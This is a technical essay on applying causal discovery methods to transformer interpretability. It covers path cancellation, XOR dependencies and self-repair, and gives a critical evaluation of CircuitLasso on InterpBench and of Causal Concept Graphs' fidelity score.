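Intervening on A alone doesn't reveal that A affects C. Raising A by one unit raises B by two, which adds 6 to C, but the direct path from A to C subtracts 6. The direct effect of −6 shows up only if we hold B fixed as we change A.

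Recordings that include B can reveal this effect too. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues note in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) that the problem disappears when the order of the variables is known. The one-test rule from the previous section then applies, and it holds B fixed. If A and both noise terms have variance 1, the partial correlation of A and C given B is about −0.94, which is easy to detect. PC misses the edge between A and C because it deletes that edge after the first test, before conditioning on B. In a network the order of the layers is known, so cancellation is mainly a danger when the analyst hasn't recorded the feature on the opposing path.

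An exclusive-or (XOR) hides both causes of a variable. Let A and B be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let C be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute this as

C = ReLU(A + B) − 2 ReLU(A + B − 1).

Knowing either A or B alone leaves C at even odds. All three pairs are independent, so PC deletes every edge in its first round, even though A and B together determine C. Knowing the layer order helps only if the test can detect non-linear relations. The partial correlation of A and C given B is also zero, so Fisher's Z would miss the dependence no matter how much data was available.

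The indirect-object task contains an XOR. Suppose every sentence uses the names Mary and John. Let A be 1 if Mary comes first, and let B be 1 if the sentence repeats whichever name came first. The answer is "Mary" if exactly one of A and B is 1, and "John" otherwise. In a balanced set of sentences, neither A nor B alone is correlated with the answer.

### Does training make cancellation a coincidence?

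The usual defence of causal faithfulness is that randomly drawn weights almost never cancel exactly. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) states that this requires a continuous prior over the parameters, which gives the cancelling values zero probability.

Training selects weights rather than drawing them at random. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) argue in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* that cancelling paths arise by design in engineered and evolved systems, because these systems need to be stable. Their example is a gene that affects another directly and through a third gene, which compensates when the first is suppressed. Something similar may explain the negative heads. McDougall and colleagues speculate that these heads curb overconfidence, since a very confident prediction reduces the loss only slightly when it is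 right but increases it a lot when it is wrong. They also suggest that early heads learn to copy words too readily and later heads learn to correct them.

Training can also produce redundancy. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, caused it. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed one layer's output at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. Compensation was strongest when they removed a middle layer's output, with later layers restoring about 70% of the drop in the logit.

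Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from models running on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated to some degree, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Part of this repair was a side effect of how the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before producing logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. By a rough estimate, this amplification alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

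These results weaken the assumption of randomly drawn weights, but they don't show exact cancellation, because the repair was incomplete on average. The defence fails for the XOR example for a different reason. The independence there depends on the inputs and holds only when B is 1 exactly half the time, a balance researchers often create deliberately in their prompts.

### Near-cancellation

For an algorithm working from finite data, effects that nearly cancel are almost as bad as effects that cancel exactly. If the direct weight from A to C is −5.9, the total effect of A on C is 0.1 and their correlation is about 0.03. A standard test at the 5% level needs roughly 3,800 samples for an even chance of detecting that correlation. With a weight of −5.99, it needs about 384,000. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis et al., 2026) points out that a sample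 with no correlation can't establish that the cancellation is exact, because the true correlation may be too close to zero for that sample to detect.

Recording millions of tokens is easy, but with that much data even trivial correlations become statistically significant. To get a readable graph, an analyst then has to drop weak edges, including those that are weak because dependencies nearly cancel.

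Near-violations are not rare even when weights are random. Uhler and colleagues studied how often a correlation that PC relies on falls below a threshold in linear models with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For variables joined in a single ring (ignoring the arrows' directions) and a threshold of 0.01, their lower bound gives about 24% of weight settings for ten variables and 59% for thirty.

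### Why removing one component can mislead

Ablation can also miss dependencies. In the "A or B" network from the first section, when both nodes are 1, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, but removing both does. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Recordings can reveal dependencies that single ablations miss if A and B vary independently across inputs, because the output will then be correlated with each of them.

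Backup heads are harder to find in recordings because the name movers nearly always work on these sentences. More varied text may help, since Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also move names on some ordinary inputs.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show two different reasons an ablation can have no effect. The model's output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. In erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. In self-repair, f is 0 while x equals u and becomes u when x is set to 0, so y is u either way. If u is 5, setting x to 0 leaves y at 0 in the first case and at 5 in the second. The ablation doesn't change the output in either case, even though x contributes 5 to it before the ablation.

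### Intervening on several things at once

One response is to measure each path separately. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, replaces a head's output with its value from another input, but only along chosen paths. The rest of the network receives the original value. In the cancelling example, raising A by one along only the direct path changes C by −6, and raising it only through B changes C by +6. Wang and colleagues used this method to identify the name movers, even though removing them had so little effect. But path patching along the direct route leaves the backup heads as inactive as usual, so it doesn't show that they could take over.

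Joint interventions can show this, and Mazaheri and colleagues built a discovery algorithm on them. The algorithm first intervenes on each variable alone and records which others change. In the cancelling example, intervening on A changes B and intervening on B changes C, so the algorithm keeps A → C as a candidate even though intervening on A alone leaves C unchanged. It then holds B fixed and intervenes on A again. This time C changes, which confirms the edge.

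In simulations with ten variables and about 25 edges, methods that relied on independence tests made about 15 to 19 edge errors when paths cancelled, while this algorithm recovered most of the structure. The algorithm would still miss the XOR, because C equals 1 half the time whichever value A alone is set to. A network allows a finer comparison, since flipping A while keeping the input the same flips C every time.

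The algorithm needs on the order of n² interventions for n variables, but some may have to fix nearly all the variables at once. Searching for every possible stand-in would take far more interventions, because any group of components might matter jointly. Wang and colleagues wanted to check that their circuit and the full model stay similar whichever of the circuit's heads they remove from both. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tested only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced no large gap between the circuit and the model. A greedy search, which added heads one by one to widen the gap, found subsets whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

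### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

If a group is small enough, every subset of it can be tested. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons, using a different group for each question. The questions had two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz copied the neurons' activations from a run on the first step alone (who is the main character?) and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba".

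| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons switch the answer | Size of the smallest subset that does so | Of these questions, those with two non-overlapping subsets that each do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never switched an answer. A researcher who found one of the effective subsets could easily mistake it for the mechanism, even though a completely different subset would have had the same effect.

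Some of this non-uniqueness may reflect how close the model was to switching answers. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data. The neurons' effects were also roughly additive, so many combinations can overturn a small lead without being separate routes to the answer. The search was exhaustive only within each group of 12 neurons, which Yavuz chose for their measured or estimated individual effects. Choosing them this way would tend to leave out a pair that matters only in combination, as in an XOR.

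In a second experiment, on questions about capital cities, the measured effect of the neurons depended heavily on the replacement value. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the chosen neurons their values from other capital questions also changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model relied on the signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about the particular city.

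### Different circuits for the same task

Redundancy also makes automatically extracted circuits unstable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must predict D. It varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. It extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with ACDC, an algorithm that repeatedly removes the connections whose patching affects the output least.

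Rare and common tokens gave different circuits, but the differences had little to do with function. Connections found for one frequency band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits. According to the study, when several routes can do the same work, small differences in the data determine which ones the algorithm keeps.

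The tests could detect real differences between circuits. In small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, with separate components for each rule, the circuits differed in both structure and function. For ordinary models, though, a single extracted circuit is an unreliable standard for evaluating a causal discovery algorithm, because the algorithm could be scored too low for finding a different circuit that works equally well.

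## CircuitLasso: sparse regression on transformers whose circuits are known

Testing causal discovery on a network whose circuit was fixed in advance is fairer than checking its output against an extracted circuit. The closest thing to such a test is an evaluation of CircuitLasso, a method from June 2026 that works from recordings alone. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran it on 17 small transformers with known circuits and counted the wrong edges.

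### Regressing each component on the earlier ones

The method starts with activations from L places in the model, such as the output of each attention or perceptron block. Each place supplies d numbers. CircuitLasso predicts every number at a later place as a weighted sum of all the numbers at earlier places. If H is the table of recordings and A holds the weights, it solves

minimise ‖H − AᵀH‖² + λ‖A‖₁, with A[i, j] = 0 unless i comes before j.

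The nonzero weights become the arrows.

These are almost the same as the separate regressions that NOTEARS reduces to when the layer order is known. The best-known weakness of NOTEARS is that it tends to infer an arrow's direction from the variances. Yin and colleagues point out that knowing the layer order also removes this weakness, because the order already fixes each arrow's direction.

Layer order does not determine which of several earlier components is the parent. In the linear version of the three-feature network, where B = A/2 and C = 2B, the penalty favored A as the parent of C, and a change of units switched the result to B. CircuitLasso rescales all predictors to the same size before fitting, so units no longer matter. But after rescaling, A and B are identical columns, and the penalty is the same however a positive weight is divided between them, so it does not favor the true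 parent, B.

Yin and colleagues do not claim that a theorem guarantees their arrows. They accept that a transformer only approximately satisfies the assumptions of the usual theorems for linear models, which are causal sufficiency, independent noise and linear relations. They call the regression a surrogate, meant to find which components influence which others but not by how much. They treat the residuals as linearisation error, because the same prompt always produces the same activations.

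The original three-feature network, where B = max(0, A − 1), shows how this error differs from noise. The best straight-line prediction of B is 0.7A − 0.3. For A = 0, 1, 2 and 3, B minus the prediction is 0.3, −0.4, −0.1 and 0.2. These errors are a fixed function of A, whereas the noise in a textbook model would be independent of A.

Yin and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that a real dependency will generically produce a nonzero coefficient. The XOR example is an exception, since both coefficients are zero when the inputs are balanced. The bigger problem is that a nonzero coefficient doesn't imply a real dependency. In the rival network from the second section, B gets a coefficient of 2 even though it has no effect on C.

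### Building a transformer around a circuit

The test models come from InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained to contain known circuits. Of these, 85 began as short programs in RASP, a language whose operations match those of a transformer. The compiler Tracr turns each program into weights that carry it out exactly, so the circuit is known. But most of the compiled network's weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a normal model. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a more ordinary network to match the compiled network's internal computation.

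The new network is trained with three losses, two of which involve swapping values between inputs. For the first, the template and the new network both run on an input b, but one component of the template and its assigned counterpart in the new network are given the values they would have on another input, s. The loss penalises any difference between the two outputs. The second, the strictness loss, penalises any departure from the correct answer for b when the same kind of swap is made in a component of the new network that has no counterpart in the template. The third is an ordinary loss for wrong answers.

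Gupta and colleagues use a small example to show why the strictness loss is needed. A program computes 3x + 2, and a network has three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose that component computes 3x + 2 while the other two add x and −x. The extra terms cancel, so the network's output is correct and the network passes every test that swaps the circuit's component. But swapping just one of the extra components changes the output, which the strictness loss penalises. The training therefore discourages the kind of cancellation outside the circuit that hides dependencies from independence tests.

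Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they passed all such swaps on validation data. The models' tasks include computing the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", spotting spam keywords and removing repeated tokens. Yin and colleagues used these 16 models plus one trained on the indirect-object task. They call this last one the "real" case, but it is a six-layer model, not GPT-2 small, and its circuit is a simplified, three-part version of the one Wang and colleagues found.

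The known circuits are a good but imperfect answer key. When Gupta and colleagues swapped single components outside the circuits of the 16 models, no component changed more than 9% of the outputs, and most changed none. Replacing all the outside components at once with their average values did more damage, lowering accuracy below 85% in half of the models. Accuracy fell to zero in the model that computes fractions, although 84% of its answers were still within 0.25 of the right value. Replacing so many components at once can push any network into unusual states, so the drop doesn't prove that the circuits are wrong.

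Components outside the circuit may also act as backups for one another, which swapping them one at a time would miss. To discourage this in later additions to InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues changed the strictness loss to swap a random half of the outside components together. They trained the 16 main models before that change.

### Distances on 17 tasks

Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, and with EAP-ig, a more accurate variant. They scored each graph by its structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges one must add, delete or reverse to reach the true circuit. Because the order is fixed, no edge can point the wrong way, so every error is a missed edge or a false one.

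The table gives their averages for all 17 tasks and averages for the 16 program tasks, calculated from their appendix. The last row gives the scores for a graph with no edges.

| Method | Mean SHD, 17 tasks | Mean SHD, 16 program tasks | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 2.35 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | 2.06 | about 60 s |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 2.19 | 49.1 s |
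| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 33.7 s |
| Empty graph | unknown | 3.31 | none |

Yin and colleagues summarise the result as "efficiency at parity of accuracy". The linear version took a third as long as EAP-ig. The two methods had the same mean and spread on 11 of the 16 program tasks, and on the other five the linear version's mean was equal or worse, by at most one edge. The nonlinear version scored best but was slower than EAP-ig.

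The regression's running time grows with roughly the square of the number of recorded places, while the gradient method's grows with the length of the prompts. Regression therefore saves the most time when the prompts are long and few places are recorded.

The distances look small mainly because the circuits are small. The 16 program circuits have 53 edges in total, and none has more than eight. An empty graph misses every edge and still has an average distance of 3.31, not far from EAP's 3.08. The linear version's average distance is 29% lower than the empty graph's.

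The linear version found about 23 of the 53 edges and added 7 false ones, while EAP-ig found about 27 and added 9 false ones. Missed edges made up 81% of the linear version's errors. Its L1 penalty could help explain this, because such a penalty tends to keep one of several similar predictors and drop the rest. But missed edges also made up most of the errors for EAP-ig (75%) and EAP (72%), so the penalty can't be the whole explanation.

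The linear version of CircuitLasso did worse than an empty graph on three tasks: detecting trends in numbers, removing consecutive duplicates and extracting unique tokens. All seven of its false edges came from the trend and unique-token tasks. All three tasks compare tokens at different positions, and CircuitLasso loses information about position because it averages its recordings over the tokens of each input before fitting. However, EAP-ig doesn't need that average and had the same distance as CircuitLasso on both tasks with false edges, so the circuits may just be hard to find.

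At the other extreme, nine of the tasks have circuits with only two edges. Most of these tasks process each token separately, for example by checking whether a word has an odd number of letters. A single component can do that, and the two edges are presumably its input and output. The linear version found one of the two edges in seven of these tasks and neither in the other two. If the circuits have this form, more than half of the benchmark hardly tests whether a method can choose between candidate parents.

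The indirect-object task is harder. Subtracting the 16 program tasks from the overall averages leaves an SHD of about 16 for the linear version and 12 for EAP. EAP therefore does better on the one circuit that came from studying a natural model, the reverse of the result on the program tasks. Yin and colleagues don't list the number of true edges for this task, so the score of an empty graph is unknown.

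### What the comparison leaves open

An SHD also depends on how large a weight must be to count as an edge. CircuitLasso estimates a block of d × d weights between two places, and Yin and colleagues do not state how they decide whether a block counts as an edge. A looser rule might recover some of the 30 missed edges but also add more false ones.

Other studies of InterpBench avoid this problem by reporting AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026), a network trained on the known circuits of other models reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 held-out models. A second method, fitted to each model separately, reached 0.950. Yin and colleagues don't report AUROC for CircuitLasso, so it is unclear whether it ranks edges better than the results at its cut-off suggest.

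Beating EAP on InterpBench is a modest achievement. Gupta and colleagues found that EAP does poorly there, perhaps because the gradients in these models are very small. Yin and colleagues did not run ACDC, the pruning algorithm from the previous section, which Gupta and colleagues found was not significantly different from EAP-ig. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), ACDC recovered every edge of two compiled circuits, with 10 and 15 edges. Those models were compiled directly and not retrained, which probably makes their circuits easier to recover.

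### Arrows between features in GPT-2 small

Yin and colleagues developed CircuitLasso for autoencoder features, where patching every pair would take a lot of computation. They applied it to GPT-2 small with 32,768 features per layer. The inputs were 8,551 sentences from the CoLA dataset, each marked by linguists as acceptable or unacceptable English. One set of regressions predicted each layer's features from the previous layer's, and another predicted the linguists' labels from the last layer's features.

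There are almost four times as many predictors as sentences, so many sets of weights fit the data equally well, even if every feature has its own noise. The penalty selects one of them.

No one knows the true graph of the features inside GPT-2, so Yin and colleagues ablated features and measured the faithfulness and completeness of their circuits. Completeness is the share of the behaviour that survives after removing the circuit, so it should be near 0. Their circuits scored about as well as those of SHIFT, a method that finds features by patching. These scores test whether the circuit contains the right features, but they provide little evidence about the arrows between them, because two graphs with the same features and different arrows would get the same score.

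CircuitLasso also ablates edges and finds that a small subset accounts for most of the prediction. These ablations set weights to zero inside its linear model, without cutting any connection in GPT-2. The result shows that a few large weights dominate the regression, and it would be the same if those weights corresponded to nothing in the network.

Another problem is that the target is a human verdict, so the circuit's final arrows describe a classifier that Yin and colleagues fitted to GPT-2's features. GPT-2 itself need not compute any such verdict. The classifier is also weak. It was right on 95.7% of the training sentences, which were used to compute the faithfulness scores, but on only 72.8% of the test sentences. It still got 69.1% of the test sentences right when a heavy penalty shrank its weights almost to zero.

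Some of the arrows are plausible. Layers 8 to 12 contain similar features for words ending in "-self", and the arrows link them in a chain. The residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer, so changing one of these features would probably change the next.

Another arrow runs from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call it spurious and suspect that the two ideas often occur in the same sentence. One of their examples is "He said that himself was hungry". GPT-2's attention heads take no input from later words, so nothing the model computes at "hungry" can affect a feature at "himself". Averaging over the sentence removes the order of the words, which makes the arrow look possible.

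Averaging also introduces sentence length as a common cause. The "-self" feature reaches 1.53 on the last word of both "Kiss himself." and "This list includes my name on itself." Its average is 0.31 in the first sentence and 0.17 in the second, because the second has more tokens. The average of any other feature that fires once per sentence will also be lower in longer sentences, so the averages of two unrelated features can be correlated.

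Yin and colleagues also discuss whether the arrows agree with common sense. They count an arrow from hunger to eating as cause and effect, and one from eating to hunger as backwards. But these are relations between concepts in the text, and GPT-2 could use a word about eating to activate a feature for hunger, because eating suggests hunger.

### Removing gender from a classifier

The last experiment uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies where the task is to predict the person's profession. Profession is correlated with gender in the training set, so a classifier can succeed by detecting gender, but the two are independent in the test set. Yin and colleagues fitted a sparse linear classifier to the features of one layer, manually selected the important features that seemed to be about gender, and set them to zero. In a second version, they also retrained the classifier after zeroing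 the features.

| Model | Accuracy: SHIFT | Accuracy: CircuitLasso | Retrained: SHIFT | Retrained: CircuitLasso | Runtime: SHIFT | Runtime: CircuitLasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 88.5% | 90.5% | 93.1% | 94.2% | 258 s | 37 s |
| Gemma-2-2B | 72.8% | 77.5% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 371 s | 47 s |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.1% | 81.5% | 96.0% | 96.9% | 908 s | 107 s |

The runtimes are for the versions without retraining and exclude the time a person spends interpreting features. The method clearly improves on a classifier with no correction, which scored between 62% and 71%, and it is seven to eight times faster than SHIFT.

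But this experiment tests whether regression can select useful features from one layer, and it contains no edges between features. Yin and colleagues present it as a demonstration of usefulness rather than a test of circuit learning. A simpler method, a linear probe on the same kind of features, reached 90.5% and 95.0% on the two Gemma models, well above CircuitLasso without retraining. Only the paper's InterpBench experiment checks edges against a known answer.

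### Why determinism did less damage

Regression did not fail badly on InterpBench models, even though they are as deterministic as any other network. One reason is that the input is a whole sequence of tokens, not a single number as in the three-feature network, and different components respond to different aspects of it. Nonlinearity also helps, because a straight line can't reproduce one component exactly from another, and a linear fit can use the leftover variation to tell the two apart.

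That is enough to produce a definite answer, but the answer can still be wrong, as the rival network showed. The way Gupta and colleagues built the models probably made correct answers more likely. They note that the strictness loss makes components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs. A constant component can't help predict anything, so drawing an arrow from it wouldn't improve the regression's fit. This removes most of the false parents before the regression begins, which may explain why the linear version added false edges in only two of the 16 program tasks.

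When a network performs only one task, its recorded activations reveal much about which components belong to the circuit. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used autoencoder codes to identify the attention components in four compiled circuits, and ranked every one correctly. The paper notes that active heads are obviously more likely to be in the circuit. A method can pass this test by identifying the nodes, without recovering how they are connected.

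The models' architecture is also convenient. Tan and colleagues explain that InterpBench transformers have no normalisation layers, so whatever one component writes into the residual stream reaches the next through a fixed linear map. In most language models, normalisation rescales this signal by an amount that depends on the input. The components themselves are nonlinear in both cases.

Finally, the definition of the true circuit suits a method that learns from variation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that even in compiled models, the correct edges depend on the kind of ablation. For example, an edge that always carries the value 5 matters when that value is replaced with zero, but not when it is replaced with the value from another input, which is also 5. Regression can't detect such an edge either, because its value never varies. InterpBench's training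 swaps values between inputs, so it doesn't depend on such edges.

### Whether the result carries over to natural models

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test because, they argue, a method that fails on such simple models will not work on large ones. A method that succeeds on InterpBench may still fail on a language model, since each InterpBench model is tiny and performs a single task, while a language model performs many at once with the same components.

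The two settings differ greatly on the indirect-object task. In the InterpBench version, swapping a typical component of the circuit changed 99% of the answers, while swapping any component outside it changed at most 0.1%. Gupta and colleagues ran the same measurement on GPT-2 small, using the circuit of Wang and colleagues. The average effect was 2.8% inside the circuit and 0.9% outside, and some heads outside mattered more than some inside. These averages leave out the first perceptron layer, which has a very large effect but no clear label. A regression on GPT-2 would thus have to handle many components that vary, matter a little and resemble the true parents, as well as the backup heads and near-copies described in earlier sections.

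Natural models provide some evidence on a simpler question, whether recordings reveal which heads work together. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tend to be active at the same time, then ablated each group and compared the damage with that from random groups of matched heads. The groups passed this test in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, the grouping was three standard deviations above chance, but ablating the heads improved the model's predictions, so a strong pattern in the recordings did not guarantee a circuit. Arrows are harder to infer than groups, so CircuitLasso's arrows in a natural model need at least the same ablation test.

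Scoring edges in a real transformer is also difficult because, as far as Tan and colleagues know, there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for one. Interventions can still test proposed edges one at a time.

### The tests that are missing

CircuitLasso takes its objective from causal discovery but omits the search for the direction of arrows. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published results for PC, FCI, the full NOTEARS or LiNGAM on a transformer with a known circuit. LiNGAM is a linear method that infers the direction of arrows from non-Gaussian noise. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the connection between causal discovery and interpretability "an emerging frontier". *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit with 13 algorithms for finding circuits, describes the whole task as causal intervention.

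The closest thing to a direct test is a plan in Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, a page from an online guide to checking circuits. It describes a script that runs NOTEARS on the activations of attention heads and perceptron layers and scores the graph by its SHD from a reference circuit. The page gives no results, and the matching script for PC does not exist yet. The example command uses 40 prompts, which would be far too few for the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. A companion page, *C09 — NOTEARS DAG Discovery*, warns that the arrows may reflect prediction through the residual stream rather than a direct causal connection.

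CircuitLasso's score roughly indicates how well NOTEARS could do if it knew the layer order, since the two would then minimise nearly the same quantity. The score doesn't indicate how well PC would do, because PC's independence tests are more easily disrupted by deterministic relationships. Comparing the three methods directly would take little work, because Gupta and colleagues publish the true edges of each InterpBench model.

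## Causal Concept Graphs: learning arrows among features of one layer

CircuitLasso took the direction of every arrow from the order of the layers. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) instead recorded features from one of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers and used a causal discovery algorithm to infer each arrow's direction. Their graphs did much better than three baselines on a score they designed, but the score measures effects inside the learned graph, not inside GPT-2.

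### From prompts to a graph

The prompts came from ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts) and LogiQA (logical reasoning about a short passage). For each of 300 examples from each set, Meherab and colleagues averaged the layer-12 activation vectors over the prompt. A TopK sparse autoencoder trained for the task then turned each average into 256 features, keeping the 13 largest values and setting the rest to zero.

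The graph covers only the 64 most active features. Meherab and colleagues learned it with a DAGMA-style method. DAGMA is closely related to NOTEARS and also fits a sparse, loop-free weight matrix W.

Each graph kept between 5% and 6% of the possible arrows, or roughly 200 to 240 if all 4,032 ordered pairs of features are counted. There is little data to support them. Each feature has 63 candidate parents, and even if no feature outside the 64 ever fired, the average feature would be active on only about 61 of the 300 examples. The study's own summary of prompt lengths also lists the LogiQA prompts at near zero words. If GPT-2 saw almost no text, the LogiQA graphs can't describe how it reasons about a passage.

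### A score calculated inside the graph

The Causal Fidelity Score compares features that the graph marks as influential with features drawn at random. Meherab and colleagues pick a target with many outgoing arrows, set it to zero, and calculate the average change in its children. They do the same for a random target and divide the first change by the second. The score is the average of this ratio over many pairs:

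score = average of min(Δ_chosen / max(Δ_random, 0.001), 10).

The floor of 0.001 prevents division by zero, and the cap of 10 limits the influence of extreme pairs.

| Way of choosing targets | Score |
|---|---|
| Causal Concept Graph | 5.654 |
| Tracing in the style of ROME, a method for locating facts in a model | 3.382 |
| Ranking by autoencoder features alone | 2.479 |
| Random | 1.032 |

These are averages over 15 runs, five random seeds on each of three datasets, and the graph's lead is statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The difference is repeatable, but it is weak evidence about GPT-2 because of how Δ is calculated. Zeroing feature i changes the prediction for its child j by the activation of i times the weight W_ij, so Δ is the activation of a feature multiplied by the average size of its outgoing weights. Both come from the recorded activations and the fitted matrix, without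 running GPT-2 again. A feature with large outgoing weights gets a large Δ even if changing it in GPT-2 would have no effect.

The graph-based method also has a built-in advantage over the other ways of choosing targets, because it chooses them by their outgoing arrows and the score measures the strength of those same arrows.

### How a meaningless graph can score 6.6

Suppose five features don't influence one another in the network, but an algorithm has drawn three arrows among them. Every feature has an activation of 1. Feature P has the most outgoing arrows, so it is the target, with a Δ of 0.4.

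| Random target | Outgoing arrows | Δ_random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | to Q and R, weight 0.4 each | 0.4 | 1 |
| S | to T, weight 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Q | none | 0 | 10 |
| R | none | 0 | 10 |
| T | none | 0 | 10 |

The ratio for the last three rows is 0.4/0.001, or 400, which the cap reduces to 10. The average of the five ratios is 6.6, higher than the real study's score. Shuffling the feature names gives 6.6 again, so in this example the score can't depend on which features the arrows connect.

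Meherab and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that most randomly drawn features have no outgoing arrows. They argue that the reported score is a conservative lower bound because the floor and the cap can each only reduce a ratio. That is true, but without these two limits, the ratio would be infinite whenever the randomly drawn feature has no outgoing arrows.

The effect could account for nearly the whole score. If 52% of random targets had no outgoing arrows and each of those pairs reached the cap, the score would be 5.65 even if every other pair had a ratio of 1. These assumptions can't be exactly right, since they would put the random baseline at about 2.7, not 1.032. Perhaps many effects are below 0.01, so that the floor sets the ratio and the cap never applies. Either way, the score depends on the cap or the floor as well as on the arrows.

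A random graph scored near chance, but that may not count against this explanation. The learned graphs concentrate their arrows in fewer than half of the features. If we scatter 220 arrows evenly over an acyclic graph of 64 features, only about one feature in seven has no outgoing arrow. The random graph may therefore have scored badly because it lacks hubs, whether or not the learned arrows mean anything. A better control would keep the learned graph and shuffle the names of its features.

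### What an arrow within one layer can mean

Even a perfect score would not show what the arrows represent. The autoencoder calculates all 256 features from the same vector, and GPT-2 does not use one of them to compute another, so one feature cannot affect another during the forward pass.

Averaging over the prompt doesn't create such a step. At each position, layer 12 takes input from layer 11 and earlier layers at that position and the ones before it, but never from layer 12's output at an earlier position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the transformer's computational graph as one where a component can influence only components downstream of it. If an arrow represents a computational dependency, the correct graph for these 64 features has no arrows.

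Removing one feature from the layer-12 vector can still change another. Suppose we subtract feature i's decoder direction d_i, multiplied by its activation c_i, and run the same encoder on the edited vector. Feature j's value before the TopK step then changes by −c_i(w_j · d_i), where w_j is the encoder direction of j. For a given c_i, this change depends only on the overlap between two directions in the autoencoder, so it would be the same even if GPT-2 never used either feature.

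The arrows may still describe a real relationship. Two features can have a common cause in an earlier layer, their concepts can occur in the same questions, or one concept can be a special case of the other. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) deliberately learns graphs of this last kind. Its autoencoder gives each feature zero, one or several parents and uses the resulting structure to improve the features during training. An arrow from "animal" to "dog" is useful in such a graph even though neither feature computes the other. Meherab and colleagues describe their edges as "learned causal dependencies between concepts", which is a stronger claim and needs a different kind of evidence.

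### Thirteen places for 256 features

Some of the dependence between features comes from the autoencoder itself. Because exactly 13 features fire on every example, one can fire only in place of another. For example, suppose exactly one of three features fires on each example, and each fires a third of the time. The correlation between any two of their firing patterns is then −½, even if the three concepts are independent in the text.

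Suppose m features are equally likely to fire and exactly k of them do. Because the number that fire never varies, the negative covariances between features must offset their variances, and the correlation between any two is −1/(m − 1). For 256 features this is about −0.004, far too small to detect in 300 examples. The effect matters more when a few features fire nearly always. If 13 features fire on every example, and ten of them are always the same while the other three come from a second group of ten, the correlation between any two features in the second group is −0.11.

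How likely that is depends on the activations. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that TopK features tend to be always on or never on when the mean activation vector is large compared with the variation around it. Single-token activations in GPT-2 do not have this problem, but averaging over a prompt reduces the variation and not the mean. If tokens varied independently, averaging 25 of them would make the mean five times larger relative to the variation. Subtracting the mean before training removes the problem. The autoencoder can also learn to subtract it, but Simon and colleagues found that this takes a very long time when the mean is large.

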